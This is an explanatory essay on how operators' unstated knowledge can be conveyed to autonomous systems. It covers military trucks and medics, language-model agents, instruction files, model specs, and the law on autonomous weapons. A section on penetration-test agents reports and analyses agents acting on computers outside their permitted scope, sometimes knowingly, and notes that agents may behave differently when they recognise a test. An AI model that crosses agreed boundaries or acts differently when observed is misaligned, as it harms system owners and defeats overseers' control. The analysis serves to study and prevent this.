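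These experiments can show which systems a medic would trust to make decisions, but people may also trust a system that shares their faults. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order in which wounded soldiers are treated. A medic who treats lightly wounded friends before badly wounded prisoners breaks that rule and might well prefer a system that does the same, and the match would raise the system's alignment score. Attributes such as affiliation focus are much easier to defend when they are used only to choose between casualties with comparable injuries, and a programme would have to put that restriction in writing.

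An army could give each medic a system modelled on that medic, in which case a casualty's chances would still depend on who was on duty. Copying one respected medic everywhere would be more consistent, but it would spread her blind spots to every unit. The choice matters more as the medic's role shrinks. According to *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, by Kitware, one of the contractors, the second phase of In the Moment began in April 2025 and aims at delegation with no human in the loop. Measuring attributes at least shows medical commanders the options, so they can argue about them before somebody picks a training set.

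### What a tester still needs

Machine learning weakens the claim that people must make operators' knowledge explicit before a machine can use it. A truck could learn to recognise funerals from thousands of pictures that drivers had sorted, even if no driver could define a funeral. In Zave and Jackson's terms, the trained network would supply part of the machine's behaviour that nobody had managed to write into the specification, S.

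Someone still has to set the requirement, R. Suppose a tester watches the truck pass a group of mourners at walking pace. To decide whether it has failed, she needs to know what the army considers acceptable. Even though the truck learned from drivers, its behaviour may not be acceptable, because drivers make mistakes and disagree with one another. She could compare the truck with a typical driver, but someone would have to choose that standard too and decide how closely the truck must match it.

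Her criterion can be much simpler than the knowledge it tests. To test recognition, she needs a new set of pictures labelled by experienced drivers, and a limit on how many funerals the truck may miss. To test how the truck passes mourners, she needs a maximum speed and a minimum distance. She doesn't have to know how a driver recognises a funeral or judges that the mourners have noticed the truck.

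This shortcut may not be available for rare situations, though. If no recording includes a wounded person lying across the road, a test set drawn from the same recordings won't include one, and the truck will pass the test. The tester can add the case only if somebody has told her that it can happen and what the truck should do.

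## Giving instructions to language-model agents

Most of the machines described so far rely only on what somebody has written into them or recorded for them. A language model has learned from an enormous amount of text, including textbooks, manuals, court judgments and complaints about colleagues, so an agent built on one can meet some expectations that its user never stated.

Suppose the office that runs the army's supply trucks tells such an agent to free up space on the shared drive, but doesn't tell it to keep the service records of trucks still in use. The agent may keep them anyway, because its training data included plenty of text about why people keep service records. It may also delete a folder called "old routes", which the drivers use whenever the coast road floods. In Zave and Jackson's formula, the model supplies some of H, the operator's contribution. But nobody has a list of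 what it supplies, and the next version may supply something different.

### What fills the gaps in a contract

People give each other incomplete instructions all the time, and economists and lawyers have studied why this usually works. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies that research to machines. An ideal contract would specify what a worker receives for every action in every possible state of the world. Hardly anyone can write one, because the parties can't think of everything, drafting is expensive, and a court can't verify some of the things that matter. Even an order for 100 pounds of peas, with a price and a delivery date, leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

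A designer who trains a machine with rewards has the same problem. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss a robot that earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. After training, a vase appears in its path. The reward includes no penalty for breaking vases, so the robot knocks it over. A person paid by the box would walk around the vase, even though her contract doesn't mention vases.

She does so because the written terms are only part of her contract. Courts and customs add implied terms, such as taking reasonable care of the client's belongings. If she breaks the vase, she may feel ashamed, lose future work or have to pay for it. Both sides know this beforehand, so the client can leave vases out of the contract, and the worker can trust that nobody will blame her for an unfinished job if the client locks her out.

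A rule about vases would not be enough for the robot. If the boxes contain equipment that trauma patients need urgently, nobody cares about the vase, unless the patients believe that breaking it will anger the gods and slow their recovery. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want machines that can work out what a community would condemn in the circumstances and count that condemnation against an action, rather than machines with one community's values built in.

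In 2018 no machine could do much of this. Today's language models can explain why a mover should avoid the vase and what exceptions there might be, so they have much of the ability to predict what people will judge to be wrong. They still lack local facts, such as who uses the "old routes" folder. It is also less clear whether condemnation deters them. It deters people partly because courts fine them and employers sack them, and partly because they learn as small children to feel guilty about breaking rules. A language model pays no fines, so any comparable deterrent has to come from its training, and a model that can explain a norm can still act against it.

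### How often models guess what a prompt leaves out

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how many unstated requirements language models meet. They drew up 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks (explaining code, advising travellers and writing product descriptions). One was that travel advice should warn about the weather. Each prompt stated ten of the 20, and they checked the answers against the full list. This let them compare how often a model met the same requirement when it was stated and when it wasn't.

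In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. Leaving a requirement out of the prompt lowered the rate at which they met it by 22.6% on average and by 93.1% in the worst case.

The models were much better at guessing requirements about the format of an answer, such as opening with a summary, than requirements that apply only in certain circumstances, such as the weather warning. They reached the 98% mark in 70.7% of cases for the first kind and 22.9% for the second. Much of what operators know is of the second kind. For example, the driver who stopped outside the quiet village would have driven on if it had been Friday at prayer time. The 41.1% figure is therefore probably too optimistic for the knowledge that an autonomous system needs.

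The study may be too pessimistic in other ways. Some of the requirements were matters of taste, such as using analogies, and leaving those out doesn't mean a model lacks common sense. A requirement stayed on the list if at least one of three human judges thought it was important. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the strongest of the three in this part of the study guessed the most requirements, so newer models may well do better.

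People who write prompts are not very good at predicting what a model needs to be told. Yang and colleagues took some of their requirements from prompts that developers use, and the models met those requirements in 65.2% of cases without being told to.

An office that relies on a model's defaults risks having them change when the maker updates the model, even if the new version is just as capable. OpenAI's August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce answers that a reader could skim, unless the prompt asked for them. Across all the updates that Yang and colleagues studied, performance fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones.

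The obvious remedy is to write everything down, but this causes trouble of its own. When a prompt stated a single requirement, the models met it 98.7% of the time on average. When it stated 19, GPT-4o met each of them 85.0% of the time on average and Meta's smaller Llama 3.3 met them 79.7% of the time. If GPT-4o's failures were independent of one another, an answer would meet all 19 requirements less than 5% of the time:

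0.85¹⁹ ≈ 0.046

A few of the requirements conflicted, but many that were followed less often did not obviously conflict with any others. GPT-4o's use of analogies and examples fell by 81.3% even though the prompt still asked for them.

Stating a requirement in a prompt usually helps the model meet it but makes the model less likely to meet the others, so it helps to leave out whatever the model does anyway. Yang and colleagues wrote a program that searches for the best selection of requirements to include. For Llama 3.3, it raised average performance by 3.8% and shortened the prompts by more than 40%. But the next update may break the requirements that were left out because the model already met them, so Yang and colleagues recommend checking the complete list whenever the prompt or the model changes. The organisation therefore still has to write the full list, even if the prompt includes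 only part of it.

### Expectations an agent has to discover

An agent acts as well as writes, and it may be able to find what its user left unsaid in a calendar or a settings menu. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026), from the AI training-data company Labelbox, tests whether agents do this, using 205 tasks on a simulated iPhone. In one task, the user wants to listen to a podcast with a colleague, each using one of the colleague's AirPods. The phone sends different sound to each ear, and its balance is set well to the right. Besides connecting the AirPods, the only step the user mentioned, a good agent switches the sound to mono, centres the balance and restarts the podcast, which stops when the mono setting changes.

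The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, did everything required in 48.3% of the tasks and met 72.7% of the individual criteria. Newer models were not always better, as GPT-5 completed 44.9% of the tasks but its successor GPT-5.1 completed only 20.5%. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter also examined 156 runs in which an agent partly succeeded. Some agents acted without looking around first, some turned on the main feature but missed the settings it depended on, and some changed a setting without checking whether the change should be temporary.

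These percentages don't show how well agents perform in ordinary use. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept a task only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed, so they discarded the tasks that every model passed. The agents also couldn't ask the user questions, and the marking depended on someone's judgement of what the user wanted. For example, the audio balance may be set to the right because the user hears badly with the left ear. In that case, an agent that centres it for the podcast should restore the setting afterwards, but the marking scheme for this task doesn't require that.

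Agents can miss requirements that are absent from a request even when they are allowed to ask questions. An agent can ask about a missing constraint only if it suspects that there is one. *EComAgentBench* (2026) tests agents on 662 shopping tasks and lets them ask the shopper up to ten questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 met 88.1% of the constraints in the shopper's request, 69.8% of those in the shopper's profile and 70.9% of those it could learn only by asking.

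*MapSatisfyBench* (2026) infers what users want from anonymised map-service records instead of inventing it, by comparing what people typed with what they did next. If someone searches for a restaurant and rejects four that have no parking, that person probably came by car. This brings the test closer to real needs, but behaviour can always have more than one explanation, and the person may have disliked the four menus.

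The agent in the supply office could have discovered that the "old routes" folder mattered by checking when somebody last opened it. But if the drivers had printed the routes and pinned them up in the cab, the folder would look abandoned. Nothing on the drive would show that they still rely on it to print new copies, so someone would have to tell the agent.

### Instruction files for coding agents

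Programmers already write down knowledge that might otherwise go unstated for coding agents, which are language-model agents that write and change software. Many code repositories, including more than 60,000 public ones, now have a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md that the agent reads before it starts. The file usually describes the project, its tools and its conventions.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the files help. The researchers collected 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had written such a file, and added 300 tasks from well-known projects that had none. Four coding agents attempted the tasks without a file, with a file generated by a language model and, where one existed, with the developers' own file. A task counted as solved if the changed program passed a set of tests.

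Generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5% on the well-known projects and 2% on the others, while the developers' files raised it by 2.4%. None of these changes was large enough to rule out chance. Both kinds of file made the work more expensive, by 20 to 23% for generated files and by up to 19% for the developers' files, because the agents searched more, read more and ran more tests.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) reports a smaller experiment with newer models. Claude Code attempted 15 tasks and OpenAI's Codex attempted 17, three times under each of three conditions.

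| What the agent received | Claude Code's success rate | Codex's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| The whole file from the start | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| A set of notes to consult when needed | 55.6% | 52.9% |

The differences are small, but the experiment was also small. Khatri calculated that it had only a 57% chance of detecting a true difference of 30 percentage points. The larger study by Gloaguen and colleagues is better evidence that the files do little to improve success rates.

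The agents followed the instructions but did not succeed more often. Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents used uv, a Python tool, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. Khatri examined the runs that narrowly failed and concluded that the agents had lacked skill, not information. In one run, the program had to renew its login before the login expired, but the agent instead made it try again after being refused. Khatri treats this as a poor design choice, but early renewal could also be an unstated requirement that a colleague who knew the project might well have mentioned and a longer file could have included.

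The tests may also not have measured what the files are good for, since they check that a program works, while many of the instructions concern how a team likes its programs written. A programmer who ignored every team convention could pass all the tests and still make a lot of work for everyone else. To make the tests fair, Gloaguen and colleagues had also used a language model to rewrite the vague descriptions of the 138 tasks as precise ones. This was reasonable, but it removed some of the vagueness that an instruction file might have helped with.

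Khatri did find one useful line. The file for a project called opshin warns that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full set an average of 3.67 times per task without the warning, 2.44 times with the file, and 1.67 times with the notes. Its working time fell by about 24%. The result needs repeating, because it covers only five tasks, Codex showed no such effect, and Khatri noticed the pattern only after the experiment. But the warning is the sort of thing a colleague would tell a newcomer, who could otherwise learn it only by running the tests.

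Overviews of the project were less useful because they didn't help agents find the right files sooner, presumably because agents can look through the folders themselves. Gloaguen and colleagues advise developers to leave out generated files for now, and to write down only what an agent needs and can't already find in the project's documentation. In the supply office, "the drivers use the old routes when the coast road floods" would qualify. "Be careful when deleting files" would lengthen the prompt without giving the agent any new information.

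### Rules, and the reasons for them

An instruction file covers one project. The companies that make language models also write general guidance for how a model should behave everywhere, and they use it in training. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls the one for its Claude models a constitution.

The Model Spec centres on a "chain of command", which determines whose instruction applies when those from OpenAI, a developer who builds a product on the model, and the user conflict. It resembles the ranked rules that Censi and colleagues proposed for cars, but ranks people and organisations instead. OpenAI explains in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that the framework also covers incomplete instructions. An agent should fill in the missing details itself while carefully controlling its effects on the world.

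In the October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) lists staying within bounds and expressing uncertainty among the ways to limit the harm from a model's mistakes. OpenAI also asks agents to work within an agreed scope of autonomy, which sets out the smaller goals an agent may pursue, the side effects it may cause and when it must stop and ask. The supply office might agree that its agent may move files to an archive but not delete them, and must ask before touching any folder opened in the past year. If the agent then misunderstood "old routes", the drivers would still get their folder back.

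Anthropic published its current constitution in January 2026. Mor, Abend and colleagues note in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that it runs to 84 pages and is addressed mainly to Claude. *Claude's constitution* sets a few "hard constraints" that Claude should never break, but mostly describes the considerations Claude should weigh and the reasons for them. Anthropic compares this to trusting experienced senior professionals to use their judgement instead of giving them a checklist. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that to exercise good judgement in new situations, a model has to understand why Anthropic wants certain behaviour.

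Anthropic also worries that a rule can teach a model unintended lessons. Suppose trainers teach a model always to recommend professional help when someone raises an emotional subject, even when this doesn't help the person. The model may learn to put protecting itself ahead of helping people, and do the same on other subjects. Explaining the reason for the rule makes the model more likely to learn the intended lesson. MYCIN's tetracycline rule also left out its reason.

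But a reader who knows the reason for a rule can argue that the reason doesn't apply in the current case. A user might persuade a model of this, or the model might persuade itself. Anthropic accepts that firm rules are more predictable and harder to manipulate, so it keeps some for cases where a mistake would do serious harm. Both companies' documents combine rules with reasons. OpenAI explains many of its rules, and Anthropic also ranks the people who give Claude instructions.

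Researchers could test whether giving a model reasons along with rules works better than giving it rules alone. They could train two copies of a model on the same rules, give one copy the reasons as well, and compare the two in situations the rules don't cover. Anthropic says it expects explanations to make good values more likely, and acknowledges in *Claude's new constitution* that Claude may not always live up to the document.

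Researchers have looked for gaps and contradictions in written guidance for models by testing the models on hard cases. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated many requests that force a choice between two legitimate values. They gave these to 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and the models' answers diverged markedly on more than 70,000 of them. Strong divergence was a good sign of a problem in the guidance, such as two principles that contradict each other or one that can be read in several ways.

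A supply office could use the method on its own instructions by giving the same order to several models, or 50 times to one, and looking at the cases where their actions differ. This finds places where the text leaves a choice open, but not places where all the models make the same wrong guess. Some of the gaps will be the kind Hart described, where nobody has yet decided, for instance, whether saving space matters more than keeping old routes.

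### When an agent leaves the exercise

Companies hire professional testers to break into their computer systems and report the weaknesses. The client and the tester agree in advance which systems the tester may attack, and testers learn to stop at that boundary even when they can see a way past it. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, disclosed that agents being tested had acted on systems outside their assigned exercise, some real and some simulated.

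Suppose a hospital asks an agent to look for weaknesses in its booking system, which runs on three computers, and the agent also breaks into a fourth. The agent might do this for any of three reasons, each of which calls for a different remedy.

| Explanation | What happened | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The limit was never stated | The instructions said "test the booking system" and did not list the computers | Listing them |
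| The agent misjudged the situation | It knew the limit but took the fourth computer for one of the three, or for part of a simulation | Clear labels, and a check before each new computer |
| The agent understood the limit and crossed it | It knew that the fourth computer was off limits and went ahead to finish the task | Different training, and barriers that don't rely on the agent's cooperation |

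A written requirement reliably fixes only the first of these, and only for the limits that somebody thought to write down. A human tester treats any computer that isn't on the list of permitted ones as forbidden. An agent that assumes unlisted computers are allowed has missed a rule that every professional in the field understands to be implied. Adding the fourth computer to a list of forbidden ones would not stop such an agent from treating a fifth as allowed.

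A current model is unlikely to lack the general norm, because the texts it learned from contain countless statements that nobody should break into other people's computers. Investigators can check by describing the case to a fresh copy of the model and asking whether the tester may proceed. If it answers no 100 times out of 100, the agent did not lack the norm, but it may have failed to recognize that the norm applied. Nurses who can recite the hand-washing rule sometimes forget to follow it on a busy ward, and an agent 300 steps into a task may similarly have lost track of a sentence at the start.

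Investigators could learn more by repeating the exercise in a sealed copy of the network. Suppose they run it 200 times under each of three conditions. With the original instructions, the agent goes beyond the three permitted computers in 60 runs. When the instructions list those computers, it does so in 14 runs, and when every other computer is also labeled with its owner's name, in four. In this invented case, listing the permitted computers prevented 46 of the 60 violations, and adding the labels prevented another ten. The remaining four are the most worrying, because the agent had been given both the limit and the owners' names.

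Such a count can mislead because the labels may have worked by reminding the agent of the limit, in which case those ten runs were not really misjudgements. An agent may also behave better when it recognises a test. Investigators can read the agent's written reasoning, and a sentence such as "this computer is out of scope, but I need its password file" is strong evidence that it understood the limit. If no such sentence appears, that is much weaker evidence that it didn't understand, since a model's written reasoning may leave out what influenced it.

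Training can unintentionally produce agents of the third kind. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on a result from economics about jobs with several parts, only some of which an employer can measure. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, they spend less time on whatever the tests leave out, so a flat salary can be better for the pupils. An agent's trainers can easily measure whether it finished the task, but restraint is harder to measure, particularly in exercises where every computer within reach is a legitimate target. An agent rewarded thousands of times for finishing and hardly ever for stopping may learn to treat a boundary as one more obstacle.

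A human tester who crosses the agreed boundary risks being sued for breach of contract, prosecuted and denied future work, but an agent faces none of these risks. A client who can't rule out the third explanation needs a boundary that holds whatever the agent decides, such as a network with no outside connection and passwords that work on only three computers.

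## Deciding which judgements stay with people

Even after interviews, rules and training, a machine will still lack some of what its operators know. For each gap, the people in charge can keep the machine out of situations that require the missing knowledge, have it stop or ask when such a situation arises, leave the decision with a person from the start, or do without the capability. A programme will probably use all four options in different places, as it would the four repairs to Zave and Jackson's formula.

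### Choosing between the options

Nobody has managed to write down how the driver of an army supply truck tells a funeral from a riot. If a trained network also confuses the two too often, the army could keep its uncrewed truck away from crowds. A restriction like this is easiest to apply when the truck can measure whether it is complying. The truck can compare its position with a map and the time with a timetable, but it can't check whether a crowd round the next bend is friendly. The army would have to use a cruder restriction, such as keeping the truck out of villages on market days and Fridays.

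Out of 100 trips, the truck would meet a crowd on perhaps five. If the ban rules out 30 trips, including four of those five, the truck meets a crowd on one of the remaining 70, so the rate falls from 5% to 1.4%. Crewed trucks have to make 26 trips that the uncrewed truck could have made without meeting a crowd.

If the truck stops and asks instead, a supervisor has to understand the pictures it sends, decide and reply. That might take 90 seconds, which does no harm at a roadblock but is far too slow if someone is shooting at the truck. The supervisor may also be busy with other trucks. If 20 trucks each call once an hour for two minutes, the calls take up 40 minutes of the hour. But if a bridge closes and all 20 call together, the last truck waits 38 minutes. Radio links can also fail when they are most needed, because an enemy who plans to attack a convoy has good reason to jam its communications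 first.

How readily the machine should ask depends on what a mistake would cost. Let p be the chance that its own choice is wrong, L the harm if it is, and c the cost of waiting for an answer. If the supervisor would choose correctly, asking is worthwhile when

p × L > c

A 1% chance of hitting a mourner justifies a long wait for a person's answer, but the same chance of taking the slower of two roads justifies almost none. The machine has to estimate the chance of error itself, though, and its estimate is least reliable in unfamiliar situations. A truck that mistakes a funeral for a traffic jam, and puts the chance of error at one in a million, won't ask anyone. So where a mistake would be grave and the machine can't detect when it is likely to make one, a person has to make the decision in advance or the army has to give up the task.

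| What the truck meets | Time to decide | Can the truck recognise it? | A sensible choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A barrier across the road | Minutes | Yes | Stop and ask |
| A funeral in a village street | Seconds | Not reliably | Keep out of villages at likely times |
| A wounded civilian on the verge | Minutes | Sometimes | Send a crewed truck where this is likely |
| A gunman among bystanders | Seconds | No | Carry no weapon |

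### Weighing civilian harm against military advantage

Much of the argument about leaving decisions to machines concerns proportionality in the law of war. Under the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, commanders may not launch an attack if they expect the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. They must also verify that the target is military and take feasible precautions to reduce harm to civilians.

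Suppose an enemy fuel depot stands next to a market, and bombing it would probably kill six civilians. If the fuel is for tanks that are about to attack a city, a commander might accept those deaths. If the tanks surrendered yesterday, the same deaths would clearly be excessive, but a sensor pointed at the depot couldn't detect the difference because nothing there has changed. The law also doesn't specify how many civilian deaths would be justified to destroy a given amount of fuel.

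The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in 2009 that machines might follow the laws of war more consistently than soldiers, who sometimes break them out of anger or fear. The machines would only have to do better than soldiers, not be perfect. Schieman (2024), in *LAWS and the Law*, grants that better compliance would be an excellent reason to build them, but argues that three difficulties make following the law much harder than it looks.

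Laws range from concrete to abstract. A computer command is completely concrete, since anyone who understands it knows what to do. A moral principle such as treating people with respect is so abstract that a person has to work out what it requires in each case. Laws also differ in that some forbid things while others permit them.

Their words also shift in meaning. The Protocol requires "all reasonable precautions" in attacks at sea or in the air. This rule can be very strict or almost empty depending on what people call reasonable, which depends on the norms of their community.

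Finally, nobody can apply one law without considering the others. The 1907 Hague Regulations forbid killing enemies "treacherously", which lawyers generally read as a ban on assassination, though a newcomer would be unlikely to infer that from the wording. Schieman also discusses the Geneva Conventions' protection of medical vehicles that display a red cross or red crescent. In some counter-insurgency campaigns, the rules of engagement have let soldiers attack unmarked vehicles even when they seemed to be giving medical care, because fighters often used such vehicles to recover weapons. A soldier has to reconcile that permission with the purpose of protecting medical vehicles.

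### A design with the legal tests built in

Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, propose dividing the work between learned components and ordinary, readable code. The learned components would list the possible attacks, predict their results, and score each result for military advantage and civilian harm. The scoring network would learn from results that people had already scored. The code would then apply the legal tests to the network's scores.

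With IH for the expected incidental harm, MA for the expected military advantage and p now standing for the highest acceptable ratio, an attack passes the proportionality test if

IH / MA ≤ p

Here are some invented scores for the fuel depot, with p set at 0.5.

| Attack | Harm | Advantage | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large bomb at noon | 6 | 8 | 0.75 |
| Large bomb at night | 3 | 8 | 0.38 |
| Small missile at night | 2 | 5 | 0.40 |

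The code rejects the attack at noon. Another test, meant to minimise civilian harm, selects the option with the lowest ratio of civilian harm to military advantage. It therefore selects the large bomb at night over the missile, even though the bomb does 50% more harm. Kwik and colleagues use a ratio because the law doesn't expect commanders to give up too much military advantage to reduce harm. A lawyer might still say that the missile is the right choice. An advantage of writing the tests out is that she can find the line of code she disagrees with.

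She can't do the same with the scores. If the network rated the advantage of the noon attack at 12 instead of 8, the ratio would fall to 0.5 and the attack would pass. Kwik and colleagues accept less transparency in this part because the law sets no rigid standard for estimating harm and advantage, and commanders' own estimates are subjective. But this makes the most disputed judgement the hardest to inspect. The people who score the training examples in effect decide how many lives a depot is worth, and someone still has to choose p.

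Averaging also hides the choice between options with the same expected harm. A commander may not regard a 10% chance of killing 30 people as equivalent to the certainty of killing three.

Kwik and colleagues' proposal is a position paper, and they do not claim that the whole system could be built in practice. They acknowledge that telling combatants from civilians may remain very difficult, but they expect that software will soon be able to tell military aircraft from civilian ones.

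### Difficult or impossible?

The hybrid design answers part of Schieman's objection, because it represents some laws explicitly and can combine a strict ban from a weapons treaty with a test that involves weighing. It doesn't settle what "excessive" means, because that now depends on p and the training scores. It also applies a fixed set of tests, whereas Schieman thinks following the law includes comparing each case with earlier ones and adjusting one's understanding of both.

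Schieman allows that machines may overcome these difficulties, as human brains have, and sooner than people expect. He also has some sympathy for the reply that a weapon only has to act as the law requires, whether or not it follows any rule. But he worries that a network trained on lawful attacks might learn to avoid targeting civilians in most circumstances, when the law forbids targeting them in all circumstances, and that nobody could tell by looking inside the network. He adds that such networks cope badly with unfamiliar cases. Language models have become much better at applying rules to new cases since he wrote, so that point is weaker now, but it is still hard to find out what rule a network has learned.

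Decades earlier, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart made a more radical objection in *Mind over Machine* (1986), arguing that rules are for beginners. A learner driver changes gear at the speed the instructor named, while an expert sees the situation and responds without applying a rule. Experts who are asked for their rules can only offer the ones they learned as beginners, and a machine that follows those will perform like a beginner. As evidence, the brothers had Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, play at five seconds a move while adding up numbers read to him about once a second. He more than held his own against a slightly weaker master, though the sums left him little attention for analysing moves.

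Dreyfus's argument works best against programs made entirely of rules, such as MYCIN. A network that learns from examples doesn't need experts to state any rules. Chess programs now beat every human, so a machine doesn't have to think like an expert to outperform one.

But a game of chess ends in a result that both players accept, and nothing comparable shows whether six deaths were excessive. A tester can only compare the machine's answers with those of experienced commanders and lawyers, who will sometimes disagree. The arguments therefore show that automating proportionality is difficult and that success would be hard to recognise, but not that automation is impossible. They are a good reason to leave the judgement with people wherever civilians may be present, at least until someone can say what evidence would justify a change.

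Someone must also answer for a bad decision. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Military Operations*, Chateigner (2026) argues that opaque systems spread responsibility among designers, operators and policymakers, while the law assumes that whoever decides is capable of judgement. A more accurate machine would not by itself fix this. Chateigner proposes, among other remedies, making named people responsible for particular parts of the process.

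### What the United States requires

The US policy is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Department of Defense last revised in January 2023. It applies to weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

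The directive leaves "appropriate" undefined. For a gun that defends a ship against missiles, the judgement might be deciding when to switch it on. For a drone that hunts vehicles, it might include choosing the area, the hours and the type of vehicle. The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons, and it doesn't require a person to approve each target or control the weapon by hand.

Some of its other provisions are more definite. A weapon must complete its attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended, and if it can't, it must break off or get further input from an operator. Senior officials must also approve most weapons that choose their own targets, both before development and before they enter service, though some defensive systems under human supervision are exempt.

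A flexible standard makes sense for weapons as different as these. But testers can't measure a weapon against "appropriate levels of human judgment" until the reviewers decide what is appropriate for that weapon, just as "well clear" couldn't be tested until it was defined numerically.

In June 2026, President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and yearly reviews after that (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). He also called for AI systems that respect the chain of command. The revised directive had not appeared by late September, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, so the 2023 wording was still in force. In July, Tan argued for updating the definitions rather than replacing them in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026).

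In April the Pentagon approved a new edition of its targeting doctrine without publishing it. Bloomberg reviewed a copy, and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries its report. The doctrine describes humans as initiating actions in current systems, and envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always "in the loop" for critical decisions. The official was describing present practice, so the statement doesn't strictly conflict with the future the doctrine envisions, but monitoring actions is a different job from initiating them.

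Suppliers have also tried to set limits. Anthropic wanted its contract to bar the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the Pentagon be able to use them for any purpose it considered lawful. Anthropic sued after the administration tried to stop federal agencies from using its chatbot, as AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports.

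### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed international rules for such weapons for more than a decade under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, blinding lasers and other arms. The convention's review conference ended early on 21 November 2026 without agreeing to negotiate a binding treaty. Instead, a group of government experts has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

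Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed treaty negotiations. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey preferred a non-binding agreement, according to the Guardian, as summarised in RBC-Ukraine's *Россия не сняла возражений*. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision.

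A vote in New York the month before had looked more decisive. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* reports that 163 states supported a resolution calling for negotiations, five opposed it (the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea) and nine abstained. But a state can want negotiations without wanting to be bound by the result. China's position is particularly unclear because it abstained in October, yet RBC-Ukraine lists it among the countries open to a new protocol.

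Some delegates who opposed a treaty thought the existing law of war was sufficient. That law, including its rule on proportionality, does already apply to autonomous weapons. Supporters replied that the weapons raise new problems. The UN human rights office, for example, doubted that machines can make the complex assessments the law requires, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users can't predict, and to restrict the rest.

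The experts had already lost some of their more testable wording in September. The Washington Post, as relayed by IANS, reported that US and Russian diplomats had removed requirements that people review targets identified by AI and that weapons be predictable and reliable. The text kept a statement that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement. An inspector could check whether someone had reviewed a target, but would find it much harder to check for "control and judgement".

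An attack on 6 July shows how such wording can be disputed. A Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) describes how the New York Times reported that operators had directed the drone towards the station and that software aboard then chose the exact target, apparently some propane tanks. If that is right, governments could argue for years about whether choosing the station but not the exact target amounts to human control.

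### When the person can't do the job

Leaving a decision with a person helps only if the person can make it well. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why automation makes this less likely. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave operators with the rest, which tend to be the hardest. Operators also get less practice, so their skill declines. When something goes wrong, they have to take over from a machine whose recent actions they may not have followed.

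Bainbridge had seen process operators come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

Later studies support much of this. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to find polyps during colonoscopies. In examinations without the AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so something else may have contributed to the fall, but the doctors were experienced and the AI had been in use for only a few months.

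In a simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017), 26 drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control from an automated car when there was no emergency. At 70 mph, a car travels about 60 metres in the shorter time and 800 in the longer. A handover designed for the average driver would give the slowest drivers too little time to take over.

People may also intervene too little. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from a person or an AI system. Those who knew a little about AI tended to rely on it too much, and did so more than those who knew a lot. The participants were members of the public, so trained officers may behave differently.

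Trained crews have made similar mistakes, though. In March 2003 a US Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both men aboard. The system had wrongly classified the aircraft as an incoming missile. British investigators found that the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and that the battery lacked some communications equipment that could have given it a wider picture. The crew made the final decision, but they had little information beyond the system's classification.

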